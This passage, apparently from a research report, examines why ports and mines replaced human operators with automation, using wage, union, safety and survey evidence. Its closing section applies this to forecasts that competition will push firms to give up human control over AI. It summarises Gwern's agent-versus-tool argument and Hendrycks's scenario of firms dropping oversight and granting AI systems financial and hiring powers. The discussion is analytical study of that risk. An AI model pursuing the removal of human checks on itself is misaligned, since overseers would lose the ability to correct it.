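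The unions' fear of lower wages suggests that labour rent was at stake. A crane driver has a rare skill, and the ship's schedule depends on that one person. If software does most of the work and more people can learn the rest, the job may survive but pay less. However, the unions' fear is evidence of the likely effect, not of the company's motive, and an employer could want remote cranes for reliability alone.

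### The East Coast strike of 2024 and the contract of 2025

The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), accepted much less automation than the ILWU. Its 2018 contract banned fully automated terminals and allowed new semi-automated equipment only after both sides agreed on staffing. When that contract expired, 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024. They suspended the strike after employers offered to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, provided that the two sides settled automation by 15 January (Wiseman, 2025, *U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers*).

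The strike shows how much pressure dockworkers can apply. The raise will add an estimated $4.95 billion to labour costs through 2030, according to an S&P Global article. The National Association of Manufacturers claimed in *Dockworkers Ratify Labor Contract* that the strike had cost the US economy as much as $2 billion. At that rate, an eight-day strike would cost the economy more than the raise adds to labour costs in six years. The manufacturers wanted the ports open, which gave them a reason to choose a high estimate. Most of the loss would also have fallen on the ports' customers, so the terminal owners had less reason to avoid strikes than these figures suggest.

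Talks over automation broke down in November. The union said the employers' proposals for semi-automated equipment would eliminate jobs. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), said the union's demands would move the industry backward (Journal of Commerce, 2024). In December, President-elect Trump publicly sided with the union. The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, and nearly 99% of union members voted for it (ILA, *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports*, 2025). The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

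The deal still bars full automation but lets terminals add semi-automated cranes if they hire more people, so the union overstated it when it announced that it had won "full protections against automation". Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers must add one job per semi-automated crane, including cranes they already have. The Port of Virginia has 116 such cranes and plans to buy 36 more, so the rule could create 152 jobs there. In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the cranes, not operate them. Labor Notes adds that a semi-automated crane needs less labour than a conventional one, even with the extra job.

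The raise increases the saving from each job a crane eliminates, while the hiring rule offsets part of that saving. At 2,000 hours a year, a job at the top rate costs $78,000 under the old pay and $126,000 under the new, leaving out benefits. Suppose a semi-automated crane eliminates two jobs, and the old contract required no new ones. The crane would have saved $156,000 a year under the old contract. Under the new one it saves $252,000 but requires an extra job at $126,000, so the net saving falls to $126,000. For a crane that eliminates three jobs, the net saving rises slightly, from $234,000 to $252,000. The new contract therefore discourages the use of cranes that save little labour and mildly encourages the use of those that save a lot.

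USMX denied that it had ever sought to eliminate jobs. Its *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing modern yard cranes, with an equal increase in hours worked. If so, the terminal used as much labour per container as before. The benefit of the cranes would then have been space, which would make the employers' stated motive believable. But one terminal chosen by the employers can't settle the question, and workers could still lose work at terminals where volume doesn't grow.

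### Realised labour savings in the United States and China

The survey by Knatz and colleagues covered all six automated terminals in the United States and all six in China, so comparing the two countries gives a rough test of how unions affect the savings from automation. Managers rated lower labour costs on a scale from 0 to 7, both as a reason to automate and as a benefit achieved.

| Terminals | Importance of reducing labour costs | Realised reduction |
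|---|---|---|
| China (6) | 5.66 | 6.33 |
| United States (6) | 4.66 | 4.16 |
| US West Coast (3) | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| US East Coast (3) | 3 | 2.6 |

Knatz and colleagues think the gap between 4.16 and 6.33 probably reflects the strength of US dockworkers' unions. American dockworkers usually drop their opposition in exchange for job protection, but the researchers knew of no case in China where dockworkers had won concessions over automation. No Chinese terminal reported more than minor opposition from dockworkers.

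The difference between the two US coasts complicates this explanation. The three West Coast terminals scored 5.6, not far below China, even though all of them reported strong opposition from dockworkers. The three East Coast terminals scored 2.6, although only one reported strong opposition. The western terminals are fully automated and the eastern ones semi-automated, so the western terminals replaced more kinds of worker. A union could still be responsible for the difference if its contract rules out full automation. But the East Coast terminals may also have had little interest in saving labour, since they automated mainly to handle larger ships.

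The scores are managers' opinions about a handful of terminals, not measured amounts of money. Chinese wages are lower, so a score of 6.33 in China could represent fewer dollars per container than 4.16 in the United States. The comparison supports the view that unions reduce the savings from automation, but it doesn't show by how much.

The scores also help to separate employers' private motives from their public statements. On the East Coast, the low score for labour costs fits the employers' claim that they weren't trying to eliminate jobs. On the West Coast, labour costs scored 6.3, so employers who talked about competitiveness were at least partly talking about labour costs. However, a manager who wants to cut labour costs may mean ordinary wages, labour rent or both.

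The survey item closest to bargaining power is "human factors", which covers illness and the risk of labour disruption. As a reason to automate, it scored 6.2 in Europe and 4.33 in China. The report gives the US score as 4.33 in one place and 3.33 in another. Either way, US managers rated this reason no higher than Chinese managers did, even though unions are strong in the United States and weak or absent in China. Some managers may have been reluctant to admit that they wanted to avoid strikes. The European score is better evidence of that motive, but it could also reflect concern about illness.

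### Truck drivers and train drivers in mines

Bargaining power probably mattered much less for driverless trucks. Unions had lost most of their power in the Pilbara's iron ore mines well before the trucks arrived. The owner of the Robe River mine defeated its unions in a dispute in 1986, and Hamersley Iron, now part of Rio Tinto, moved most of its workers to individual contracts in the 1990s. Truck drivers could have stopped a mine by acting together, but they had no strong organisation to coordinate them.

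Much of mine drivers' high pay made up for long shifts, heat and weeks away from home, so most of it was not labour rent in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense. Even drivers with no bargaining power would work elsewhere if a mining company didn't pay extra for these conditions.

Suncor is a harder case, because its oil sands workers belong to a large union, Unifor, so part of the $200,000 that each worker cost the company may have been rent. Driverless trucks would probably have been profitable even without that rent. If it was 35%, the US average that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for automated jobs, each worker would have cost about US$119,000 without it, still above the US$109,000 at which a driverless truck breaks even with no increase in output. But if Suncor saved only 2.7 people per truck, as its announcement implied, the trucks would have needed the rent or some extra output to be profitable.

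Unifor also doesn't seem to have made automation too expensive, since Suncor went ahead with a plan to eliminate a net 400 jobs. Rio Tinto, with weak unions, and Suncor, with a strong one, both bought driverless trucks on a large scale. Both had expensive labour at remote sites.

Train drivers had more leverage than truck drivers. Rio Tinto's railway carries ore from its Pilbara mines to the coast, so a few hundred drivers could hold up exports from every mine. The company ships more than 300 million tonnes a year. At an assumed price of $80 a tonne, each day of a stoppage would delay about $66 million of sales once the stockpiles at the ports ran out. The train drivers were also better organised and bargained collectively. In 2018 Rio Tinto finished replacing them on its main ore trains with AutoHaul, a system that runs the trains with no one on board.

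This matches the conditions under which an owner would want to escape a union's bargaining power. But Rio Tinto had other good reasons to automate the railway. Trains no longer have to stop to change drivers, and the company no longer has to bring drivers to remote stretches of track. Its stated reasons were safety and productivity. AutoHaul clearly reduced the train drivers' ability to stop exports, but that doesn't show that Rio Tinto built the system for this purpose. Rio Tinto also automated its trucks, whose drivers had much less power to disrupt the company's operations.

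## Predictability as a condition and as a motive

Predictability affects the decision to remove operators in two ways. Driverless machines need predictable surroundings, which cost money to create. Owners also want predictable output, and may accept slower machines to get it. Strikes, illness, breakdowns, bad weather and late ships all make it hard to predict how much a mine or terminal will handle next week.

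Predictable surroundings help explain where companies can remove operators, but not why they want to. An owner with orderly roads and a fenced site may automate only to save on wages. The claim that owners also automate to make operations steadier requires evidence that they wanted steadier output and got it.

### Preparing a site for driverless machines

Driverless trucks follow mapped routes, so the map has to be updated as the mine changes. Mines usually update routes and boundaries every day and send them to the trucks over a wireless network, as the mining consultant Aidan Ayres explains in Leonida's *Optimizing Autonomous Haulage*. Suppose trucks add ore to the edge of a stockpile on Monday, and loaders dig that edge away on Tuesday. If the stockpile reopens on Wednesday without a new survey, a truck could drive off it because its map still shows Monday's edge.

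Other vehicles in the area carry GPS and an emergency stop that can halt the driverless fleet. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to separate driverless fleets from manned operations where possible and to provide another route for people who aren't involved. It also suggests stopping work in bad weather, which reduces output.

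Some sites change the work itself to make it more predictable. *Lessons Learned From Industrial Applications of Automated Trucks* (Log, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2023) describes a Norwegian limestone mine where driverless trucks carry stone to a crusher, mostly through narrow tunnels. Stone blocks and digital fences close off the route, and wooden walls stand where the surroundings have too little texture for the trucks' laser sensors. Human drivers used to collect stone wherever the latest blast had left it. The mine added a stockpile so that the driverless trucks could always load in the same place, though someone presumably now has to move the stone there.

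Log and colleagues point out that simpler conditions can make up for a machine's limited abilities. The automated snow-clearing trucks they studied at Oslo's airport have no sensors to detect obstacles, because the airport has to keep its runways clear anyway.

Most containers come in standard sizes, which is an advantage for ports. But Knatz and colleagues note that open-top containers and unusual weights usually require manual intervention, which interrupts the automated operation. Terminals also need steady volume to spread the cost of their equipment. Knatz and colleagues warn that if volume is unsteady or the work isn't repetitive, an automated terminal costs more per container than a conventional one.

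### Ruts and mud at Suncor

Suncor's oil sands mines show how expensive unpredictable ground can be. When the company began looking at driverless trucks around 2013, mines had used them only in the deserts of Western Australia and northern Chile, mostly on hard rock, according to Anne Marie Toutant, a Suncor vice president. Suncor's ground in northern Alberta softens in rain and summer heat. The company built ice rinks and mud puddles to test the trucks on.

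One of the biggest problems came from the trucks' precision. Human drivers take a slightly different line on each trip, which smooths the road. The driverless trucks ran "in exactly the same path every time", Toutant said, and could dig themselves into ever deeper ruts in summer. Suncor and the manufacturer had to develop software that varied the route. Moore (2020), in *Suncor speeds up Komatsu 980E fleet automation at Fort Hills*, describes this as adding variability to a system "predicated on consistency".

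The Yimin coal mine spreads out its trucks' paths to deal with ruts, a problem other mines also face. *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that experts still disagree about how wide roads should be and how much trucks should concentrate their loads on the same strip.

Ken Smith of the union Unifor complained to the trade magazine E&P in 2018 that Suncor's driverless trucks ran on "tabletop roads" during the trial while manned trucks struggled through dips elsewhere. Smith had jobs to defend, but if he was right, better roads explain some of the trial's success.

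Wet ground remained a problem for years because trucks that slipped stopped and waited for someone to intervene. In spring 2025 the company introduced software that helps them keep their grip. Suncor's *When the going gets muddy, Mud Mode gets going* estimates that the first version let the trucks move about six million extra tonnes, worth $25 million. That is about $180,000 for each of the 140 driverless trucks now at the site, in roughly a year. Even if these are Canadian dollars, that is large compared with the US$338,000 per truck that Suncor might save in wages each year. That earlier estimate assumed that driverless trucks haul as much as manned ones, which may not be true in mud.

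The new software also makes Suncor less dependent on predictable ground. A company can simplify the site or make the machine more capable, and as machines improve, more sites become suitable for them.

Even a well-prepared site can suddenly become unpredictable. In early 2019, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine after heavy rain made them lose traction. A month earlier, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, a truck backed into another that had stopped because of a Wi-Fi outage. Leonida attributes both collisions to external factors rather than to a failure of the autonomous system. But the trucks still depend on good traction and a working network, so poor road conditions and network outages limit how reliable they can be.

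### Consistency instead of speed

Drewry analyst Neil Davidson argued in Port Technology in 2016 that automation mainly provides "stability, predictability and consistency of performance", which he considered "arguably much more valuable" than faster ship handling. He called it a misconception that automation automatically increases speed. Automated equipment doesn't need breaks, makes fewer errors and can keep working in winds that might stop a manually operated yard. It also reduces uncertainty about staffing, including the risk of strikes.

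A hypothetical example shows why a shipping line might prefer a slower terminal. The line books a berth window, a fixed period in which its ship can use the quay, and wants the terminal to finish within it on 95% of calls. If unloading times follow a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve), 95% of them are shorter than the average plus 1.645 standard deviations. The terminal therefore needs

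window = average + 1.645 × standard deviation

| | Average unloading time | Standard deviation | Window for 95% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual terminal | 24 hours | 4 hours | 30.6 hours |
| Automated terminal | 26 hours | 1 hour | 27.6 hours |

The automated terminal takes two hours longer on average but can promise a window three hours shorter. Its window is shorter only if the promise has to hold on more than about 75% of calls. If the line needed the ship to finish on time for only half of its calls, the manual terminal could offer 24 hours and the automated one 26.

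The variation also has to fall enough to make up for the lost speed. McKinsey's respondents estimated that productivity drops by 7% to 15%, which would lengthen a 24-hour call to between 25.8 and 28.2 hours. To match the manual terminal's window, the automated terminal would have to reduce its standard deviation from 4 hours to 2.9 if productivity fell by 7%, and to 1.4 if it fell by 15%.

Real unloading times probably don't follow a normal distribution, because a breakdown can easily make a 24-hour job ten hours late, but a terminal can hardly finish one ten hours early. Automation could make long delays more common if the machines handle routine work steadily but stop when something unusual happens. The supplier of the driverless trucks at the Norwegian limestone mine told Log and colleagues that there would probably be more downtime than with drivers.

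Suppose the automated terminal usually performs as in the table, but a fault adds eight hours to one call in ten. Its average rises only to 26.8 hours and its standard deviation to 2.6, still well below the manual terminal's 4. But the window needed to cover 95% of calls rises to 34 hours, longer than the manual terminal's. If faults affect only one call in fifty, the window is 27.9 hours. A shipping line therefore needs to know how often long delays happen, as well as the average and standard deviation.

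There is only weak published evidence of how much steadier automated terminals are. Davidson gives no measurements. McKinsey's respondents thought that automated ports were more predictable but generally less productive. This matches Davidson's argument, but it is also opinion. The terminal managers surveyed by Knatz and colleagues rated lower variability at 5.63 out of 7 as a reason to automate and 5.47 as a benefit achieved, so Knatz and colleagues list it among the benefits that terminals overestimated. But the gap is small, and a manager could consider lower variability a very important reason to automate while expecting only a modest improvement.

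Managers who reported steadier performance also tended to report being better at meeting shipping lines' targets (a correlation of 0.755). Knatz and colleagues take this as confirmation that automation's operational gains lie mainly in consistency. The correlation falls short of confirming this, because managers who are happy with a project may rate all of its benefits highly.

Some of the steadiness may also come from preparing the site rather than removing the operators. A terminal that handles only standard containers at a steady volume would run more evenly with human drivers too. Davidson lists volatile work among automation's drawbacks, because a terminal's activity can change from minute to minute and from year to year. Terminals with irregular ship arrivals may therefore be among the hardest to automate, even though they may have the most to gain from steadier handling.

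### When steadier output is a productivity gain

Steadier output is itself a productivity gain if irregular work had forced someone to keep spare capacity and automation lets them use it. In that case, an owner who automates for consistency is also automating for productivity. In the example, a berth booked back to back all year has room for 286 windows of 30.6 hours or, with automation, 317 windows of 27.6 hours. If enough ships want the extra windows, the automated terminal can serve 11% more ships at the same berth, although each takes longer to unload. Its cranes would work about 20% more hours, so productivity improves only if the extra calls are worth more than the added running costs and the cost of the automation.

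If no extra ships come, the terminal handles the same cargo with slower cranes, and its productivity hasn't risen. The shipping line may still benefit, because a ship that can count on a shorter stop can sail more slowly and burn less fuel. That is a productivity gain for the transport system as a whole, but it won't appear in crane rates or the terminal's output. The terminal might also attract customers from a less reliable rival, which would give it a good reason to automate even if the two terminals together handled no more cargo.

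Mines can benefit from steadier output too. The 2026 review of mine planning reports that driverless trucks have more predictable cycle times, speeds and fuel consumption, which makes production easier to plan. "This is all about consistency," Suncor's executive vice president Peter Zebedee says in the company's *The future of Canadian mining is autonomous*, adding that a large driverless fleet allows "safe and steady production". Company publicity is weak evidence of motive, particularly since Suncor had earlier told investors about the wages it would save. But Suncor has a clear use for consistency, because its trucks feed extraction plants that need ore continuously.

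Suppose such a plant can process 100,000 tonnes a day and has nowhere to store ore. If manned trucks bring 80,000 tonnes one day and 120,000 the next, the plant can't process the extra 20,000, so it averages 90,000 a day. Driverless trucks that bring 95,000 tonnes every day would raise its output by almost 6%, even though they can haul 5% less. With a stockpile to even out deliveries, however, the plant could process 100,000 tonnes a day with the manned trucks, and switching to driverless ones would reduce its output by 5%. The driverless trucks are therefore worth buying for their consistency only if a stockpile would be impractical or cost more.

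## How the motives rank, with safety and rival firms

Wages, unions, steadier output and safety each gave some owners a reason to remove operators, though the claim leaves out safety. The best evidence on how these motives rank at ports is the survey by Knatz and colleagues, in which terminal managers put safety first and competition from automated rivals second to last. No comparable survey of mining companies seems to exist, so the ranking for mines has to rely on accident figures and companies' own statements.

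### What terminal managers said

Between February and July 2021, the researchers sent a short questionnaire to the operators of the world's 63 automated terminals, and 32 completed it. The respondent was usually the chief executive, chief operating officer or managing director. Respondents had to know why the company had automated and how automation had turned out, so the researchers sometimes tracked down people who had changed jobs or retired. Respondents scored 14 motives from 0 (not a factor) to 7 (maximum importance), then scored the benefits on a similar scale.

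| Motive | Average importance | Terminals scoring it 7 | Terminals scoring it 0 | Benefit realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6.28 | 18 | 1 | 6.28 |
| Lower unit cost | 5.94 | 14 | 1 | 5.63 |
| Steadier performance | 5.62 | 12 | 1 | 5.47 |
| Lower labour cost | 5.37 | 13 | 2 | 5.44 |
| Round-the-clock work | 5.16 | 10 | 2 | 4.88 |
| Removing human factors (illness, labour disruption) | 5.06 | 5 | 2 | 5.59 |
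| Handling larger ships | 4.97 | 7 | 1 | 4.72 |
| Lower emissions | 4.94 | 6 | 1 | 5.38 |
| Faster truck turnaround | 4.66 | 4 | 0 | 5.03 |
| Meeting shipping lines' targets | 3.84 | 1 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Limited land | 3.63 | 4 | 5 | 4.59 |
| Testing or showcasing technology | 3.19 | 3 | 5 | 4.34 |
| Competition from automated rivals | 2.50 | 1 | 9 | not asked |
| Subsidies | 1.72 | 2 | 17 | not asked |

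Safety ranked first, which counts against the claim, but labour cost, steadier performance and the removal of human factors all averaged above 5, so managers cared about these too.

Lower unit cost ranked second and could support either side, because it can come from higher productivity or from paying fewer people. Managers who scored unit cost highly also tended to score labour cost highly (a correlation of 0.46), and no other motive had a statistically significant positive correlation with unit cost. So for at least some managers, lower unit cost probably meant a smaller payroll.

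Safety leads unit cost by only 0.34 points, which could easily be chance with 32 respondents, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Its lead of 0.91 points over labour cost is less likely to be chance.

The 14 motives did not include higher output. The closest motives were handling larger ships, faster truck turnaround and meeting shipping lines' targets, and all three scored lower than labour cost and steadiness. This fits the claim that productivity wasn't the main motive, although a manager who wanted more output had no obvious way to record that.

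The score for human factors is weaker evidence about unions than it looks. It correlated closely with the score for round-the-clock work (0.80). Many managers may therefore have been thinking about avoiding stoppages for breaks or illness rather than strikes.

If a motive drives operator removal, terminals that removed more operators should rate it higher. Fully automated terminals did rate labour cost higher than semi-automated ones (5.82 against 5.14), though the difference is not statistically significant. They rated safety slightly lower (6.18 against 6.33). They also rated human factors lower (4.00 against 5.62), the only significant difference among the 14 motives. However, six of the 11 fully automated terminals are in Pacific Asia, where dockworkers' unions tend to be weaker, so region may explain the human factors gap better than the degree of automation does.

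### Regional differences and subsidies

| Motive | United States (6) | Europe (10) | Pacific Asia (12) | China (6 of the 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6.33 | 6.70 | 5.83 | 6.16 |
| Lower unit cost | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.25 | 5.83 |
| Steadier performance | 5.00 | 6.20 | 5.67 | 6.50 |
| Lower labour cost | 4.67 | 5.60 | 5.75 | 5.66 |
| Round-the-clock work | 3.17 | 6.30 | 4.83 | 4.50 |
| Human factors | 4.33 or 3.33 | 6.20 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
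| Showcasing technology | 1.17 | 2.60 | 4.67 | 6.00 |
| Automated rivals | 1.33 | 3.10 | 2.58 | 3.16 |
| Subsidies | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 |

Safety was the top motive in the United States and Europe, unit cost in Pacific Asia, and steadier performance in China. The higher of the two US scores for human factors as a motive is probably right, because it fits the survey report's other US figures, which are a benefit score of 5.00 and a gap of 0.67 between motive and benefit.

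The Chinese scores help explain why ports with comparatively cheap labour automated at all. In China, showcasing technology scored 6.00, above labour cost. China is home to ZPMC, the largest maker of terminal equipment, and its central and regional governments use automated terminals to promote the maritime industry. Knatz and colleagues describe the automated terminal at Yangshan in Shanghai as a demonstration project for the port and ZPMC. In their summary of the 2023 version, they call the showcase motive "relatively peripheral", which is true of the world average but not of China.

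Subsidies mattered a lot to a few Asian terminals and very little elsewhere. Two terminals in China and two in Japan rated subsidies 6 or 7. Without those four, the average for Pacific Asia would fall from 3.00 to about 1.25.

The American score of 0.33 is surprising, because the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach paid much of the cost of their first two automated terminals. One of them, TraPac, also received $60 million in government grants. The managers may not have thought of this as a subsidy, because the ports generally paid for infrastructure rather than the automated machines. They may also have believed they would have automated anyway. Public money may still have mattered despite the low score, since someone had to pay for the infrastructure.

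### Why automated rivals ranked so low

Nine of the 32 managers said that competition from automated rivals was not a factor, and the other 23 rated it about 3.5 on average. This is the survey's most direct evidence on *competitive pressure*, the threat of losing business to rivals who have adopted a technology, and it suggests that the pressure was weak.

Pressure from rivals probably scored low in 2021 partly because few terminals had automated rivals. Only about 5% of terminals worldwide were automated at the time, and the first operators to automate had no one to copy. The low score therefore doesn't show that rivals would still matter little if half the terminals in a region had automated.

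General competition may have mattered more than rivals' automation. TraPac's automation became part of a Port of Los Angeles strategy called "Beat the Canal", because the port expected the enlarged Panama Canal to send more cargo to the East Coast. The threat was a cheaper or more convenient route rather than better machines. A manager in that position could rate automated rivals at zero as a motive for automating and unit cost at seven.

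Pressure from rivals may also reach a terminal through its customers. Managers who rated automated rivals as important tended to rate shipping lines' targets as important too (a correlation of 0.55). Rivals also mattered more at ports that receive larger ships, and less at terminals with more land. But even the shipping lines' targets scored only 3.84, well below safety and cost.

The survey report gives results for an item on automated rivals that does not appear in its printed questionnaire. Managers presumably filled in a different version, so the exact question they answered is somewhat uncertain.

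### How far to trust the ranking

The survey covered only terminals that had automated, which is its most serious limitation. All but one respondent scored safety between 5 and 7, and the other gave it a zero. Managers of conventional terminals presumably want fewer accidents too, and a motive that everyone shares cannot explain why some terminals automated and most did not. Wages, spare land and public money vary much more from port to port, so they may better explain which terminals automated, even though managers rank them lower.

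The survey is also missing half of the adopters. None of Australia's six automated terminals took part. They include those of Patrick, which fought its dockworkers in 1998 and is one of the likeliest cases of a company automating to escape a union. Auckland, the best-known failure, abandoned its automation project and did not answer the survey either.

Managers also have good reason to name safety as a motive, since few would tell a researcher that it mattered less than cutting jobs. The researchers promised confidentiality, which should have encouraged frankness. But some companies reviewed their answers internally at length before returning them, which makes those answers closer to official statements than to private opinions.

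Another problem is that managers scored their original motives from memory, years later and on the same form as the results. The pandemic probably affected these answers. Human factors scored a 7 as a motive at only five terminals, but as a benefit at 11. Knatz and colleagues suggest that managers came to value automation as protection against the virus, although this had not been a reason for automating.

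### Accident records

The evidence that driverless trucks are safer is fairly good, but the most quoted figure is doubtful. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analysed 998 incidents at a mine in Western Australia. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, manned trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, or 11% fewer. The usual hazard was the driver's lack of awareness for manned trucks and the condition of the road for driverless ones. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks rather than eliminating them.

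*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) identifies the mine as BHP's Jimblebar and draws a much more favourable conclusion from the same research. It reports that the overall incident rate fell by more than 90%, from 590 to 51 per million hours. This is hard to reconcile with averages of 968 and 866 for the two kinds of truck, because the overall rate in any one year must lie between their two rates. Both sets of figures could be right if the averages give equal weight to years when one kind of truck worked so few hours that a few incidents produced a very high rate. Even then, automation may not explain the whole fall, because the mine opened only in 2013 and its first years may have been its worst.

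*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a later white paper by Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, repeats the 90% figure. It relies on the same research and has Haight as a co-author, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

Company comparisons also favour driverless trucks. BHP's head of iron ore in Western Australia, Brandon Craig, told investors that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collisions than the company's non-autonomous mines, AMSJ reported. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at driverless sites and 2.76 at manned ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia and may also differ from its manned sites in other ways.

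Incident counts probably understate the safety benefit of driverless trucks, because there is nobody inside to hurt. In May 2018, a driverless truck in Western Australia slid on a wet ramp and rolled onto its cab side. That counts as one incident, just as it would have with a driver inside.

The remaining danger is mostly to people in other vehicles. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless trucks in the state regulator's public summaries from 2010 to 2021. In 18 of them a manned vehicle got into a truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one of these collisions, at Jimblebar in 2014. A controller directed a driverless truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the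 truck's path, and the two collided.

There is much less evidence about safety at ports. Knatz and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Grau, which found that converting a conventional terminal to full automation could cut the injury rate by 40%. Sisson had earlier tried to estimate the effect on the US West Coast, but they consider that attempt inconclusive. Fewer people work near moving machines at an automated terminal, but people still secure containers on the ships, and that work is one of the main sources of accidents. Managers rated the safety benefit almost identically at fully and semi-automated terminals (6.27 and 6.29), although full automation takes more people off the ground. Either most of the gain comes from automating the yard, or the scores are too crude to show a difference.

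### Whether safety alone would justify the spending

In the earlier calculation, a driverless truck added about $402,000 a year in equipment and network costs. Suppose a company is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. If safety were the only benefit, each driverless truck would have to prevent one death every 25 years to justify its added cost. A fleet of 50 manned trucks would therefore have to cause two deaths a year before replacing it made sense.

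Real accident rates are far lower. Deloitte reports that powered haulage killed nine people and injured 185 in US mining in the first half of 2021, the most deaths since 2006. These figures cover the whole country and include locomotives and underground vehicles. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical terminal with five quay cranes, whose extra equipment cost $900 an hour, would have to prevent about one death every two years through automation if it ran 6,000 hours a year.

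Injuries, damaged machines and shutdowns after an accident make safety worth more than this. Some companies may also put a much higher value on a life. But safety alone probably did not pay for many of these projects. Safety could still have made the difference in a close case, such as Codelco's first 11 trucks in Chile, where wage savings covered much, but perhaps not all, of the cost.

A company that cared only about safety would also have cheaper options, such as fitting manned trucks with collision-avoidance systems or moving the drivers to a control room, as mines do with bulldozer operators. Haight and Burgess-Limerick expect that, in the short term, remote control is more likely than automation to take operators off the most dangerous jobs, such as work on stockpiles. Remote control protects operators and keeps their jobs, so safety is a better reason to relocate operators than to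 replace them. For fast-moving trucks, however, autonomy may have been the only practical way to get drivers out of the cab.

### What mining companies say

Surveys of mining managers mostly ask about technology in general, or whether companies have adopted it. One survey of Australian mine managers ranked safety ahead of productivity and cost as a reason to invest in technology, but it offered only those three reasons and didn't limit the question to removing operators. Mining Magazine's *Automation and Digitalisation Report 2024* (2024) found that over 60% of the mining professionals surveyed had deployed automation, but that figure doesn't show why they wanted it.

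Individual statements tend to give several motives. *Autonomous Haulage Systems in Underground Mining*, a 2016 conference paper, notes that people variously list safety, direct operating costs and productivity. BHP's Craig expected significant improvements in safety, production and cost from converting up to 1,000 machines, including 220 haul trucks. An analyst quoted by Mining Technology, explaining why European mines might automate, named labour costs first and then safety.

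Haight and Burgess-Limerick come closest to a systematic account. They visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States and interviewed staff. Everyone reported better safety and health, and most reported higher productivity, especially from machines working longer hours. Companies generally said automation had caused no redundancies. The interviewees were reporting results, not ranking motives, but their reports fit the idea that mines had a stronger productivity motive than ports did.

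Safety and labour savings are hard to separate as motives because removing a driver both takes a person out of danger and saves a salary. A Caterpillar manager quoted by Price and colleagues said the company used the number of people per truck to explain "not only the safety component but also the economics behind labour". The machines that mines have not automated don't help separate the two motives either. Haight and Burgess-Limerick see no strong safety reason to automate excavators, and because one excavator loads several trucks, removing its operator would save little in wages for each tonne moved.

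There is hardly any evidence about competition with rivals as a motive. Mining Digital's *SURVEY* reports that more than half of 105 senior managers supported further automation, and it presents further automation as necessary for staying competitive. But the managers were giving opinions about the industry, not explaining their own decisions. An iron ore mine can usually sell what it digs at the world price, so a rival's driverless trucks don't take its customers directly. Automation at other mines would hurt it mainly if enough of them cut their costs to bring the price down.

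The table below rates the evidence for each finding, rather than how important the motive was.

| Motive | Ports | Evidence | Mines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | First among stated motives, but unlikely to pay for automation alone | Moderate | Often named first, with fewer collisions and near misses | Moderate |
| Lower labour cost | Important to most adopters, though Chinese wages don't explain adoption there | Moderate | Could pay for driverless trucks where labour is expensive | Moderate |
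| Remoteness | A minor recruitment problem | Weak | Raises the saving from each job removed, but also favours remote driving | Moderate |
| Bargaining power | Plausible in Europe and on the US West Coast | Moderate to weak | Minor for trucks, plausible for trains | Weak |
| Steadier output | Important to adopters, with few measurements of the result | Moderate for motive, weak for result | Useful where a plant needs continuous ore | Weak |
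| Higher productivity | Secondary to cost and steadiness | Moderate to weak | A real attraction, mainly through longer working hours | Moderate |
| Automated rivals | Little influence while few terminals were automated | Moderate | Unknown | Very weak |
| Subsidies and showcasing | Important in China and at a few other Asian terminals | Moderate | Unknown | None |

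## What the two industries imply for forecasts of pressure toward autonomous AI agents

Managers of automated terminals ranked competition from automated rivals second to last among their reasons for automating. But in several well-known arguments about AI, competition is the main reason people will give up control. Evidence from mines and ports supports part of these arguments. Companies removed people even when doing so raised output only slightly, so a supervised AI system could lose out to an autonomous agent that performs no better. However, manned terminals have survived alongside automated ones for three decades, which suggests that the pressure can act slowly and that firms can sometimes resist it.

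### The forecast in four premises

The forecast combines claims from several authors:

1. Autonomous agents will outperform supervised designs, in which an AI system only advises or needs human approval to act.
2. The difference will be large enough to matter in the market.
3. Firms that keep people in control will lose business to firms that don't.
4. Nearly all firms will therefore give up control.

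In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that "agent AIs", which act by themselves, should perform better than "tool AIs", which give answers and leave a person to decide what to do with them. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. It may also learn faster, because it can choose which data to study and how much computation to use on each problem.

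Gwern's economic argument is that people slow automated systems down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The better the software gets, the more the firm gains by removing the person. The human role in computer-assisted chess shifted in a similar way. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Gwern concedes that laws or the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

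In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes a hypothetical scenario in which firms gradually give up control to AI. At first, people check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, firms drop the checks to save time. They then give the system vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist giving up control lose out to those that don't.

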